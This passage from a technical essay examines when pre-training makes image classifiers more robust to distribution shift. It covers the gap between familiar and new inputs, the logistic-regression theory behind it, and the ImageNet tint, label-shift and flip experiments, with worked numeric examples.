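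With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent never moves farther from this minimiser, so the weights stay inside a ball around it. The curvature within the ball has a positive lower bound, so the weights must approach w* as the loss approaches its minimum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim such a bound for any closed convex subset of W. That is too general, because the curvature can approach zero as the weights grow, but the proof requires the bound only within the ball.

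If a vector is perpendicular to every training input x, adding it to the weights w doesn't change w·x, so it doesn't change the gradient. Two training runs whose initial weights differ by such a vector therefore take identical steps, and their weights continue to differ by that vector.

### An example with two weights

Suppose every training input is (1, 0), with three examples labelled +1 and one labelled −1. The second coordinate is always zero, so training never changes the second weight. The loss is lowest when the model gives +1 a probability of 3/4, which requires a first weight of ln 3, about 1.10.

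| | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (1.10, 0) | (1.10, 2) |
| Probability of +1 at the familiar input (1, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| Probability of +1 at the new input (1, −1) | 75% | 29% |

Training that starts at (5, 2) would also end at (1.10, 2), because it brings the first weight to 1.10 from any starting value. The true label at (1, −1) determines which model does better there. Under the theorem, pre-training can change predictions for new inputs, for better or worse.

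This is also an example of class imbalance. The first coordinate is always 1, so it acts as a constant term, and ln 3 is the log ratio of the class frequencies. If the frequencies reverse after training, the correct probability at (1, 0) becomes 25%, but both models still give 75%, and pre-training on balanced classes would not have changed this.

The same is true of spurious features. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, shape is correct in 80% of photographs and the setting matches in 90%. If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, the weights converge to ln 4 (1.39) for shape and ln 9 (2.20) for setting. A pre-trained model that started with a weight of 5 on shape and 0 on setting would converge to the same weights and still classify an outdoor cat as a dog.

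Suppose there is also a third coordinate, which is 0 by day and 1 by night, and all the training photographs were taken by day. The weight on this coordinate then keeps its starting value. Random initialization might set it to −2, which lowers the log-odds of "cat" by 2 in every night photograph. Pre-training on photographs from all hours might have brought it close to zero.

### A subspace is not the same as support

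The theorem suggests to Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pre-training improves robustness only when the shifted distribution contains inputs outside the support of the training distribution. However, an input can lie in a subspace but outside the support of a distribution, or in the support but outside the subspace.

Suppose the training data contain indoor cats, outdoor dogs and outdoor cats, but no indoor dogs. These three groups span both coordinates. If the loss has a minimum, the data determine both weights and therefore the prediction for indoor dogs. Under the theorem, pre-training does not affect this prediction, even though indoor dogs are out-of-support.

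If the correlation is perfect, by contrast, pre-training can determine whether the model relies on the spurious feature. Suppose every cat in the training data is indoors and every dog outdoors, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The data then determine only the sum of the weights on shape and setting, which is ln 9. A model that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 1.10, and gives an outdoor cat a 50% probability of being a cat. A model that starts with weights of 3 on shape and 0 on setting ends with 2.60 and −0.40, and gives the same cat a 95% probability.

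Adding counterexamples removes this advantage in the limit of long training, as long as the loss still has a minimum, but the advantage may fade slowly. In this coding, the majority inputs are perpendicular to the counterexamples, so only the counterexamples change the difference between the two weights. If they make up 1% of the data instead of 10%, the influence of the initial weights takes ten times as long to fade. After a fixed training time, pre-training can therefore have much more influence on the model when counterexamples are rare.

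### When the loss has no minimum

If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. The theorem then does not apply, which is a serious limitation because large networks often fit their training data perfectly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens to linear classifiers in this case. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

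w(t) = m × ln t + a remainder,

where m is the maximum-margin vector. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the direction of the weights approaches that of m whatever the start. The lower bound that Nagarajan and colleagues proved for the weight on a spurious feature therefore applies, in the limit, to a linear model on fixed features however its developer initialised it.

The same result weakens the other half of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' argument. The perpendicular part of the starting weights still stays the same, but the rest grows until it dominates. Suppose all the examples at (1, 0) in the two-weight example had the label +1. The model that starts at (0, 2) would at first predict −1 at (1, −1), but would predict +1 once its first weight passed 2. With the average loss and very small steps, this change takes about 8 units of training time. If the second weight started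 at 10, the change would take about 22,000 units.

Training usually stops long before reaching this limit, because the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/ln t. Pre-training can then also affect familiar features. The earlier four-point example, in which shape always matches the label and the setting matches it in 90% of cases, shows how large this effect can be under the exponential loss.

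| Training time | Weights on shape and setting, from a start at (0, 0) | From a start at (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.12 and 1.08 | 5.46 and 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 and 1.10 | 13.3 and 1.10 |

The pre-trained model already classifies the examples confidently by shape, so its gradients are small and it learns the setting slowly. At time 100, the model trained from zero misclassifies an outdoor cat as a dog when the cat's shape is only a fifth as distinct as in training, while the pre-trained model classifies it correctly. Both features varied in training, so an unseen direction does not explain the difference.

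This benefit requires pre-training to have favoured the core feature, because a large starting weight on the setting would persist in the same way. Stopping early does not favour core features in general either. When Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the outputs due to spurious features converged much faster than those due to core features.

### When training also changes the features

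Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that fine-tuning starts from a complete classifier. In practice, developers often attach a new last layer, so what the model learned in pre-training is in its features. If the new layer starts at zero, the initial classifier gives the same output for every input. If we treat that classifier as a single set of linear weights, the weights start at zero and contain nothing from pre-training to preserve.

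Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a linear network with two layers, one for the features and one for the output. As in logistic regression, fine-tuning does not change the features of inputs perpendicular to the training inputs. But it does change the last layer, which multiplies the features of every input, so the model's outputs for new inputs change too.

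For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pre-training has learned the feature x₁ + x₂. The only training input is (1, 0), with output 2. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Full fine-tuning, with the last layer starting at zero, changes both the feature and its multiplier. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps), it ends with a multiplier of 1.25 and the feature 1.60x₁ + x₂. This fits the training example, but the output for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2. A one-layer linear model that started from zero would output 0 there, so fine-tuning has kept only part of the benefit of pre-training.

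Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and their results in real networks were consistent with it. Over ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on reference data and 59% on shifted data, while linear probes averaged 83% and 66%. Both methods did better than training from scratch. In their theory, stopping fine-tuning early does not solve the problem, because fine-tuning never passes through weights that match the linear probe on new inputs.

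Better features could also change predictions for familiar inputs. If they let the model identify shape correctly in 95% of photographs instead of 80%, the best rule for telling cats from dogs would change from following the setting to following shape.

Nagarajan and colleagues' bounds lead to a similar conclusion for models trained to the maximum-margin limit. If pre-trained features make all the animals about equally easy to classify, using core features to fit only the counterexamples might require weights 80% as large as using them to fit every example. The weight on the spurious feature would then be at most 0.25.

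The theorem compares different starting points on the same inputs. In both cases here, pre-training has changed the inputs to the last layer, so neither contradicts the theorem. This change is probably the weakest point in extending the result from logistic regression to neural networks, since good features are a main reason for using a pre-trained model. With enough data, a network trained from scratch might learn equally good features, and the advantage would then disappear.

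Pre-training can also change the order in which a network learns features. In the very wide networks that Lim and colleagues describe, that order depends on the kernel at the start of training, and pre-trained weights generally give a different kernel from random weights. Pre-training could therefore make the network learn core features faster or slower relative to spurious ones.

### Small samples leave room for pre-training

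The subspace W is the span of the training examples, which may be much smaller than the span of the whole reference distribution. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, a new input from the same distribution will usually lie partly outside W, so the starting weights will affect its prediction. Inputs that seem familiar can therefore count as new under the theorem.

Two theories published in 2026 examine this case using diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate's coefficient is the product of its own two weights. Many solutions can usually fit a small dataset, and the theories describe which one fine-tuning reaches.

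Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find that the effect of pre-training depends partly on the scale of the initial weights, which the developer chooses before pre-training begins. At some extremes, the solution doesn't depend on pre-training at all. At another, the network reuses its pre-trained features but does not refine them. With smaller initial weights in the earlier layers, the network can both reuse and refine them, which works best when the new task needs a subset of the features used in pre-training. The same initialisation settings also affected generalisation in ResNets trained on small images.

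In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) start fine-tuning from the pre-trained coefficients. In the limit they study, fine-tuning selects the solution with the lowest total penalty. A coordinate used in pre-training adds nothing to the penalty if its coefficient keeps its sign, while any other coordinate adds the absolute value of its coefficient. If shape and setting fit a small sample equally well and pre-training used only shape, fine-tuning will therefore select the solution that uses shape.

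This reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose 20 of 10,000 coordinates matter and pre-training has correctly found 18 of them, with no irrelevant ones. Ignoring constant factors, the number of examples required without noise is 20 + 2 × ln 10,000, or about 38, compared with about 184 if the logarithmic factor applied to all 20 coordinates. When the labels are noisy, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can recover all the relevant coordinates before adding any new irrelevant ones, given enough examples and a strong enough signal. But it may keep irrelevant coordinates from pre-training.

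Both theories assume that the input coordinates are statistically independent. An irrelevant feature can then correlate with the label only by chance, and the correlation weakens as the sample grows. The correlation between cats and indoor settings is different, because collecting more photographs from the same source reproduces it. The theories therefore show that pre-training can protect against accidental correlations, but leave open whether it protects against dataset bias.

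If pre-training helps by reducing the data a model needs, it may also raise reference and shifted accuracy together, without improving effective robustness. Effective robustness would improve if pre-training helped most on counterexamples, which a small sample is most likely to lack.

### Correlations that pre-training did not contain

More training data does not always remove the influence of a network's initial weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a network that starts from random weights and fails on nearly every counterexample, despite a constant supply of fresh data. Their proof shows that, in a nonlinear network, the data alone need not determine predictions on familiar inputs within a realistic training time. It doesn't establish whether a pre-trained network that already used the correct rule would continue to use it.

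*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to expect less protection from pre-training. It considers models that learn a task together with an unwanted trait, such as a harmful persona, and assumes that the two were independent in the pre-training data. The pre-trained model therefore does not predict the correlation between them. Under the paper's assumptions, the size of the gradient grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuning data depart from the model's predictions.

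For example, suppose a trait accompanies the task in 90% of the fine-tuning data. The divergence is about 0.37 if the pre-trained model gave the trait a probability of 50%, but only 0.04 if it gave 80%. Fine-tuning would therefore push a model without the correlation more strongly to learn it. This argument requires the model to generate the trait as well as the task output, so it does not carry over directly to an image classifier that outputs only a label. Where it does apply, pre-training on data without a correlation does not guarantee that the fine-tuned model will lack it.

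## What do experiments show for familiar and for new inputs?

The same pre-trained models can be far more robust than models trained from scratch under one shift and hardly more robust under another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this with two test sets for ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes. The baseline was 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, whose accuracies followed a strong linear trend on both test sets. The researchers then measured how far above that trend 55 pre-trained models lay after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

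Some of the 55 models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80 percentage points on ImageNet-V2. The models covered many architectures, pre-training datasets and training methods, and the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. A larger model of the same sort therefore seems unlikely to gain much on ImageNet-V2. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, call effectively robust models "exceedingly rare", so the gains on sketches need explaining as much as the lack of gains on ImageNet-V2.

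The theorem about logistic regression suggests one explanation. Most sketches look unlike anything in ImageNet, so a model has to extrapolate, whereas ImageNet-V2 closely resembles ImageNet. But the two test sets also differ in difficulty and collection method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore built their own shifts, controlling what was new in them.

### Four shifts made from ImageNet

Each of the four shifts alters ImageNet in one way.

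| Shift | Reference data | Shifted data | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half the images have a tint specific to their class, and half have a random tint | Every image has a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes, chosen at random, supply 20% of the images and the other 500 supply 80% | The proportions are the other way round | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tints | Images have random tints | Out-of-support |
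| Flip | Upright images | The same kind of images, flipped top to bottom | Out-of-support |

Each tinted pixel is 75% its original value and 25% the tint colour, so the objects remain recognisable, but the tint can still be strong evidence of an image's class. If the random tints come from the same 1,000 colours as the class tints, a rule that used only the tint would be right for about 50% of the reference images but only 0.1% of the shifted ones. A real network would gain less from the tint, because many of the 1,000 colours must look nearly alike.

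Both tint shifts use ImageNet photographs with random tints as test images, and only the training data differ. In one shift, the model has seen tints, but half of them indicated the class. In the other, it has never seen a tint. If pre-training helps with only one of the shifts, the test images cannot be the reason.

Every model in this experiment was a ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes an image as patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and measured its accuracy between epochs 50 and 85 to get the baseline trend. They compared it with two pre-trained models: CLIP, and AugReg, an image classifier from a study of data augmentation and regularisation. They adapted both by full fine-tuning, with and without a linear probe first, and also fine-tuned CLIP from its zero-shot classifier. For each, they chose the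 learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) that gave the highest reference accuracy. Developers usually have to choose it the same way, because they have no shifted data.

The pre-trained models had effective robustness close to zero on the spurious tint and the label shift, and substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flip. On the two in-support shifts, starting from a linear probe or a zero-shot classifier was no better than plain full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues recommend these starting points because they limit the distortion of pre-trained features, but this does not appear to stop a model from learning a bias in its fine-tuning data.

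The result for the spurious tint is the most direct evidence for the central claim, but the bias was fairly moderate. Half of the reference images had random tints, so the model trained from scratch also had many counterexamples. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the bias, effective robustness mostly stayed near zero.

Their baseline leaves some doubt about small values. The points come from one architecture at successive epochs, so they are not independent. Miller and colleagues had found that such points often lie on the same line as models with other architectures and settings, but this need not hold for every shift. If a pre-trained model is also more accurate than every baseline point, the fitted line must be extrapolated. If the slope were off by 0.1 and the model lay 0.5 probits beyond the middle of the baseline, a predicted accuracy of 69% would be off by about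 1.8 percentage points. That error would matter little for the large gains on new inputs, but it could hide a small gain or loss on familiar ones.

### How long to fine-tune

CLIP's zero-shot classifier initially has no link between tint and class, but it learns this bias along with the task during fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP from its zero-shot classifier, varying the learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), to see whether any setting taught it the task without the bias.

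With a low learning rate or few epochs, the model stayed close to its starting point and kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint, but its accuracy was generally lower on both the reference and the shifted data. With the settings that gave the highest accuracy, the model kept little effective robustness.

The finding that pre-training does not help with the spurious tint therefore holds for models fine-tuned enough to do the task well. This does not mean that pre-trained weights never contain anything that protects against the tint. On the flip shift, by contrast, batch size had the largest effect on robustness, while the learning rate and number of epochs mainly affected overall accuracy.

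### Sorting natural images by familiarity

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and new inputs, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided each of three shifted datasets into an in-support and an out-of-support split. The datasets were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of some of the ImageNet classes.

Ideally, they would have measured how probable each shifted image is under the reference distribution. Estimating such a probability directly is very difficult for images. A ratio of two probabilities is easier, because a classifier that separates reference images from shifted ones can supply it. Suppose we pool the two datasets. By Bayes' rule,

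p_ref(x) = p(ref | x) · p(x) / p(ref)

p_shift(x) = p(shift | x) · p(x) / p(shift).

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(x), the probability of the image in the pooled data:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] × [p(shift) / p(ref)].

The classifier estimates the first bracketed term, and the dataset sizes give the second. Images with a ratio of at least 0.2 went into the in-support split, and the rest went into the out-of-support split.

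For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues pooled 100,000 ImageNet images with the 50,889 images of ImageNet Sketch, so the second bracket is about 0.51. If the classifier gives a sketch a 20% probability of coming from ImageNet, the odds are 0.25 and the ratio is 0.13, which makes the sketch out-of-support. A more photographic sketch with a probability of 40% has odds of 0.67 and a ratio of 0.34, so it is in-support. The cutoff is a probability of about 28%. For the smaller ImageNet-V2, the cutoff is 67% because ImageNet images make up a much larger share of the pool.

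| Shifted dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images | In-support share | Probability of "ImageNet" at the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | 19.2% | 67% |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | 2.0% | 40% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | 0.3% | 28% |

This calculation requires calibrated probabilities. Of the images that the classifier gives a 30% chance of coming from ImageNet, about 30% should come from it. Large networks are often overconfident, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues multiplied the classifier's log-odds by a constant fitted to a calibration set. The corrected probabilities closely matched the actual proportions. The researchers also divided each shifted dataset into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine, so that no classifier scored images it had trained on.

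On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pre-trained models had much higher average effective robustness on the out-of-support split than on the in-support split. On ImageNet-V2, average effective robustness was very small on both splits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 because it contains more hard examples, as its creators had proposed, and not because its images require extrapolation. If so, pre-training would have little to correct even in the split that the classifier marks as unfamiliar.

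Difficulty could also explain the contrast on the other two datasets. Out-of-support images are typically harder, so models trained from scratch make more errors that pre-training could correct. An effective robustness of 4 points is large if the shift lowers accuracy by 5 points and small if it lowers accuracy by 25. To control for difficulty, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured it as the share of 77 baseline models that misclassified an image. They then weighted the out-of-support images so that their distribution of difficulty matched that of the in-support images.

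For example, suppose the in-support images are half easy and half hard, while 20% of the out-of-support images are easy and 80% are hard. To match the in-support mix, the easy out-of-support images get a weight of 2.5 and the hard ones 0.625. If pre-training raises accuracy by 2 points on the easy out-of-support images and 12 on the hard ones, the weighting lowers the average gain from 10 points to 7. In the real data, effective robustness on the out-of-support splits fell after weighting, but on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R it was still much higher than on the in-support splits, so difficulty explains only part of the contrast.

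### How well the sorting works

The in-support split of ImageNet Sketch has only 162 images, so most of the 1,000 classes have none. If two models disagree on 10% of these images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging over 55 models does not remove this uncertainty, because they all classify the same 162 images. The comparison on ImageNet-R is somewhat more reliable, with 588 in-support images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried two other shifted datasets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but left them out because each had fewer than 50 in-support images.

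The classifier can detect differences between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 that people hardly notice. It marked 81% of ImageNet-V2 as out-of-support, which means that it estimated each of these images to be more than five times as likely under ImageNet-V2 as under ImageNet. If the estimates are right, such images make up less than about 16% of ImageNet (a fifth of 81%). Yet Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that examples from the two splits are difficult to tell apart. Perhaps the classifier detects something like compression or resolution, which differs between the datasets but doesn't make objects harder to recognise. If so, "out-of-support" sometimes means only that an image can be traced to the shifted dataset.

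The method has a more serious problem when a bias is strong. In the example of cats and dogs, outdoor cats make up 5% of the reference photographs and 45% of the shifted ones. The ratio of these shares is 0.11, below the cut of 0.2. The method would therefore put every counterexample to the bias in the out-of-support split, even though reversing the settings is a standard example of an in-support shift. The in-support split would contain only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, which a model can classify correctly from the setting alone.

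Low effective robustness on an in-support split is thus weak evidence about strong biases, since the split may not contain the examples that such biases harm. The natural datasets do support the claim that pre-training helps mainly on images unlike the fine-tuning data. The constructed shifts are better evidence that pre-training fails to help against dataset bias, because the experimenters knew what the bias was. Experiments on CelebA, where the bias is natural but known, also support this conclusion.

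The classifier that sorted the images was a large CLIP model pre-trained on LAION-2B, a set of about 2 billion web images with text. Some of the 55 models evaluated were pre-trained on the same data, which could exaggerate the contrast. The images that CLIP easily distinguishes from ImageNet photographs may be ones it learned a lot about, and models with similar pre-training would then do well on them too. Sorting the images again with a classifier trained from scratch would test this, though that classifier might be less accurate.

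### Other ways of dividing a shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, had already proposed a similar division. They consider features that do not determine the label, such as the setting in a photograph of an animal. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. With p for the reference distribution, q for the shifted one and z for the feature,

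diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one distribution

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

In the example of cats and dogs, z is the setting. Half of the photographs are indoors both before and after the shift, but the proportion of cats in the indoor photographs falls from 90% to 10%. The sum over the two labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for each setting, so the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is zero. If the photographs change from daytime to night and z is the time of day, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is zero.

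The two divisions do not match exactly. Diversity shift is symmetric, so it also counts features that disappear. If the reference photographs are half day and half night and the shifted ones are all from the day, the diversity shift is 0.25, although the shifted photographs contain nothing new. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would class this shift as in-support. They also count label shift as in-support, whereas Ye and colleagues assume equal class frequencies and suggest reweighting datasets that violate this assumption. Ye and colleagues score a dataset as a whole, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the density ratio to sort individual images.

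To estimate the two quantities, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell which distribution an example came from, given its image and label. They then estimated how densely each distribution's examples filled the space of learned features. One kind of shift dominated most of the datasets they measured. Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals, showed mainly diversity shift, and their version of CelebA showed mainly correlation shift. They also found a non-trivial amount of correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Part of the loss on ImageNet-V2 may therefore come from familiar features that go with different labels, in addition to any increase in hard examples. Either cause would be consistent with pre-training not helping there.

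The same study also compared ordinary training with algorithms designed for distribution shift. Most of these algorithms outperformed ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of dataset. On four datasets dominated by diversity shift, ordinary training averaged 70.5% accuracy, and only one of the 15 other algorithms averaged higher, at 71.1%. These results support treating the two kinds of shift as separate problems, but they do not test pre-training.

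DISDE, a method from Namkoong and co-authors, splits a drop in accuracy by cause. For ImageNet-V2, such a breakdown could help show how much accuracy was lost because hard but familiar photographs became more common, and how much was lost on unfamiliar ones. The density ratio alone cannot separate these losses, because knowing where an image likely came from does not explain why models misclassify it.

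### What pre-training has covered

Pre-training helps with some gaps in the fine-tuning data more than others. It presumably has to teach the model something relevant to the new inputs, and researchers disagree about what matters most.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied CLIP models that were fine-tuned for a task on several kinds of image, such as sketches and product photographs, and then tested on another kind, such as wildlife camera pictures. They first asked whether a model does better on images that resemble something in the pre-training data. For each test image, they found the nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images, and measured how similar the two were. Similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning.

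A better predictor was how well the pre-trained model already connected the image with its correct label. CLIP turns both images and text into vectors. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the image and the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", before any fine-tuning:

alignment = image vector · text vector / (length of image vector × length of text vector).

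After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect for images with high scores and could be almost zero for images with low scores. Teterwak and colleagues' alignment hypothesis is that fine-tuned models do well on a new kind of image if and only if pre-training already aligned those images with their labels.

They then used the score to divide five standard datasets into images that pre-training had covered well and images that it had not. On the well-covered images, existing methods sometimes outperformed a model trained on the target domain itself. All the methods did poorly on the other images, and the newest did no better than older ones. If this is right, fine-tuning adds little that generalizes, and success on new inputs mostly reflects what the model could do before fine-tuning.

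Some of the relationship may have simpler causes. Teterwak and colleagues found that a large fraction of the images with very low scores were mislabelled, and a model that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is marked wrong. They cleaned the data before making their splits. A clear photograph of a single object may also align well and be easy for any model, including one trained from scratch. The score therefore predicts where a fine-tuned CLIP model will succeed, but it doesn't quite measure what pre-training contributed.

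In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues varied the pre-training data's set of labels, the meaning of those labels, and the diversity, domain and number of images. The number of images affected effective robustness after fine-tuning the most, and the other properties mattered little. Naganuma et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, also report that larger models and larger pre-training datasets improve performance on shifted data, although higher accuracy on such data need not mean higher effective robustness.

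These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a larger sample from the same source contains more unusual images and so tends to cover more kinds of input. But if the diversity and domain of the pre-training data really matter so little, what those data cover does not fully explain which inputs pre-training helps with.

The best pre-trained model also varies from task to task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) compares pre-trained models that learn a task from few examples. A transformer pre-trained with a method called MSN performed best under the shifts from ImageNet and on the camera-trap photographs. A small transformer pre-trained with a different method, DINO, did better on Camelyon17, whose tissue slides do not show separate objects.

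Pre-training that helps in one test may not help with a larger or smaller change of the same kind. In experiments with many degrees of shift, *Robustness May be More Brittle than We* (2023) found that a model's robustness at one degree could be a poor guide to its robustness at another, and that CLIP and similar models were sensitive even to very small shifts. The constructed ImageNet shifts use a single intensity of tint and a complete flip, so they show only that pre-training can help with new inputs.

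### Evidence from other studies

Evidence from outside image classification is less direct. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models pre-trained for data in tables, such as credit records. Performance fell under every type of shift and with every pre-training strategy. Models pre-trained on real tables tended to score higher on the shifted data, but their scores also fell by an average of about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was, if anything, the largest drop of any group. This resembles the pattern on ImageNet-V2, where better models are not more robust for their level of accuracy. The paper does not compare these models with ones trained from scratch, so its results do not measure effective robustness.

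One of the tabular shifts is called "label shift", but its result is hard to interpret because performance is measured by ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends on the inputs within each class, not on how common the classes are, so a pure label shift would leave it unchanged apart from sampling error. If the drop in ROC-AUC is real, something other than the class frequencies must have changed too.

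A much larger study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), covers spurious correlations, unseen domains and combinations of the two. It tested more than 100,000 models, using 26 methods and 168 pairings of training and test data. Spurious correlation was significantly harder than the other shifts, even when several of those occurred together. Pre-training on ImageNet greatly improved accuracy on shifted data. For two training methods designed for such shifts, it raised average accuracy by 18 and 23 percentage points on controlled datasets, and by 14 and 17 on real-world ones.

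These averages combine several kinds of shift and do not adjust for reference accuracy, so they cannot show whether pre-training helped more with new inputs than with biased ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness* also reports that a model that generalises better under one kind of shift tends to do so under the others. This is harder to fit with the central claim, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues would expect pre-training to break the pattern, but general competence might explain it. The spurious correlations in the study were also extreme, with counterexamples making up only 1% of the training data. At that level, an input can be in-support by definition and still be almost new to the model.

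## How does the strength of the bias change what pre-training can do?

The stronger a spurious correlation is, the fewer counterexamples the training data contain. To test whether the strength of the bias changes the benefit of pre-training, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiments, varying how many images had their class's tint and how common the rarer classes were. At most settings, the average effective robustness of the pre-trained models stayed close to zero. It was higher when 90% of the reference images had their class's tint, and slightly negative when the rarer 500 classes made up only 10% or 15% of the images.

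### From shares to counts

ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. In the default version of the shift, half of them, about 640, have a random tint. When 90% have the class's own tint, only about 128 randomly tinted images remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is close to an out-of-support shift, and that pre-trained models may extrapolate better from the few randomly tinted images.

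To recognise foxes under any tint, a model needs images in which only the animal indicates the class. A network trained from scratch may learn enough from 640 such images but not from 128. A pre-trained model has probably seen many foxes already, so it may need fewer. If no randomly tinted foxes remained, a fox in any tint but the usual one would be a new kind of input.

Raising the share of images that have their class's tint from 50% to 90% changes the number of counterexamples more than it changes how strongly the tint indicates the class. Suppose the random tints come from the same 1,000 colours as the class tints, and a network can tell all the colours apart. A class's own tint is then about 1,000 times as likely in that class as in any other when the share is 50%, and about 9,000 times as likely when it is 90%. The log-odds rise only from 6.9 to 9.1, while the number of counterexamples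 falls by 80%. An ideal classifier would rely heavily on the tint in both cases, so the scarcity of counterexamples more likely explains the difference at 90%.

Gains on counterexamples also raise effective robustness more when the bias is strong. Suppose pre-training raises accuracy on randomly tinted images by 10 points and does not change accuracy on the rest. Shifted accuracy rises by 10 points, but reference accuracy rises by 5 points at a share of 50% and by only 1 point at 90%. If models trained from scratch gain one point of shifted accuracy for each point of reference accuracy, effective robustness is 5 points at a share of 50% and 9 points at 90%. A stronger bias can increase effective robustness in this way only if pre-training already produces a gain specific to counterexamples.

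### A border that is a matter of degree

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a density-ratio cut-off of 0.2 to sort natural images. For the tinted images, that cut-off would fall where 80% of the images have their class's tint. A randomly tinted image has a density ratio of about 0.5 when half of the images have their class's tint, but only 0.1 when 90% do.

The cut-off would also reclassify the more extreme label shifts. A rare class has a ratio of 0.25 when the rarer classes supply 20% of the images, 0.18 at 15% and 0.11 at 10%. If the common classes keep all their images, each rare class has about 142 images at 10%, close to the 128 counterexamples in the tint experiment. Yet effective robustness was slightly negative under these label shifts, so a low ratio does not guarantee that pre-training helps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues caution that the linear fit among the baseline models was weak at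 10% and 15%, which makes these negative values less meaningful.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines shifts along the same continuum. In "low-data drift", some value of an attribute, such as the colour red, is much rarer in training than in testing. In "unseen data shift", the limiting case, the value never occurs in training. A perfect correlation between colour and shape differs from both, because every colour and every shape occurs in training but some combinations do not.

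Wiles and colleagues tested 19 methods in more than 85,000 models, varying the number of uncorrelated or rare examples while keeping all the common ones. Pre-training on ImageNet was the most consistent way to improve accuracy under low-data drift. It also helped under spurious correlation, although generating images with the missing combinations worked better. It did not always help on tissue slides or camera-trap photographs, so the benefit depends on the task as well as on how scarce the examples are. They report changes in accuracy relative to a ResNet baseline and do not adjust for reference accuracy, so some of the gains may reflect models that are more accurate overall rather than more robust.

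### Counterexamples in language data

Research on language models had already linked the benefit of pre-training to counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied two tasks in which a model compares a pair of sentences.

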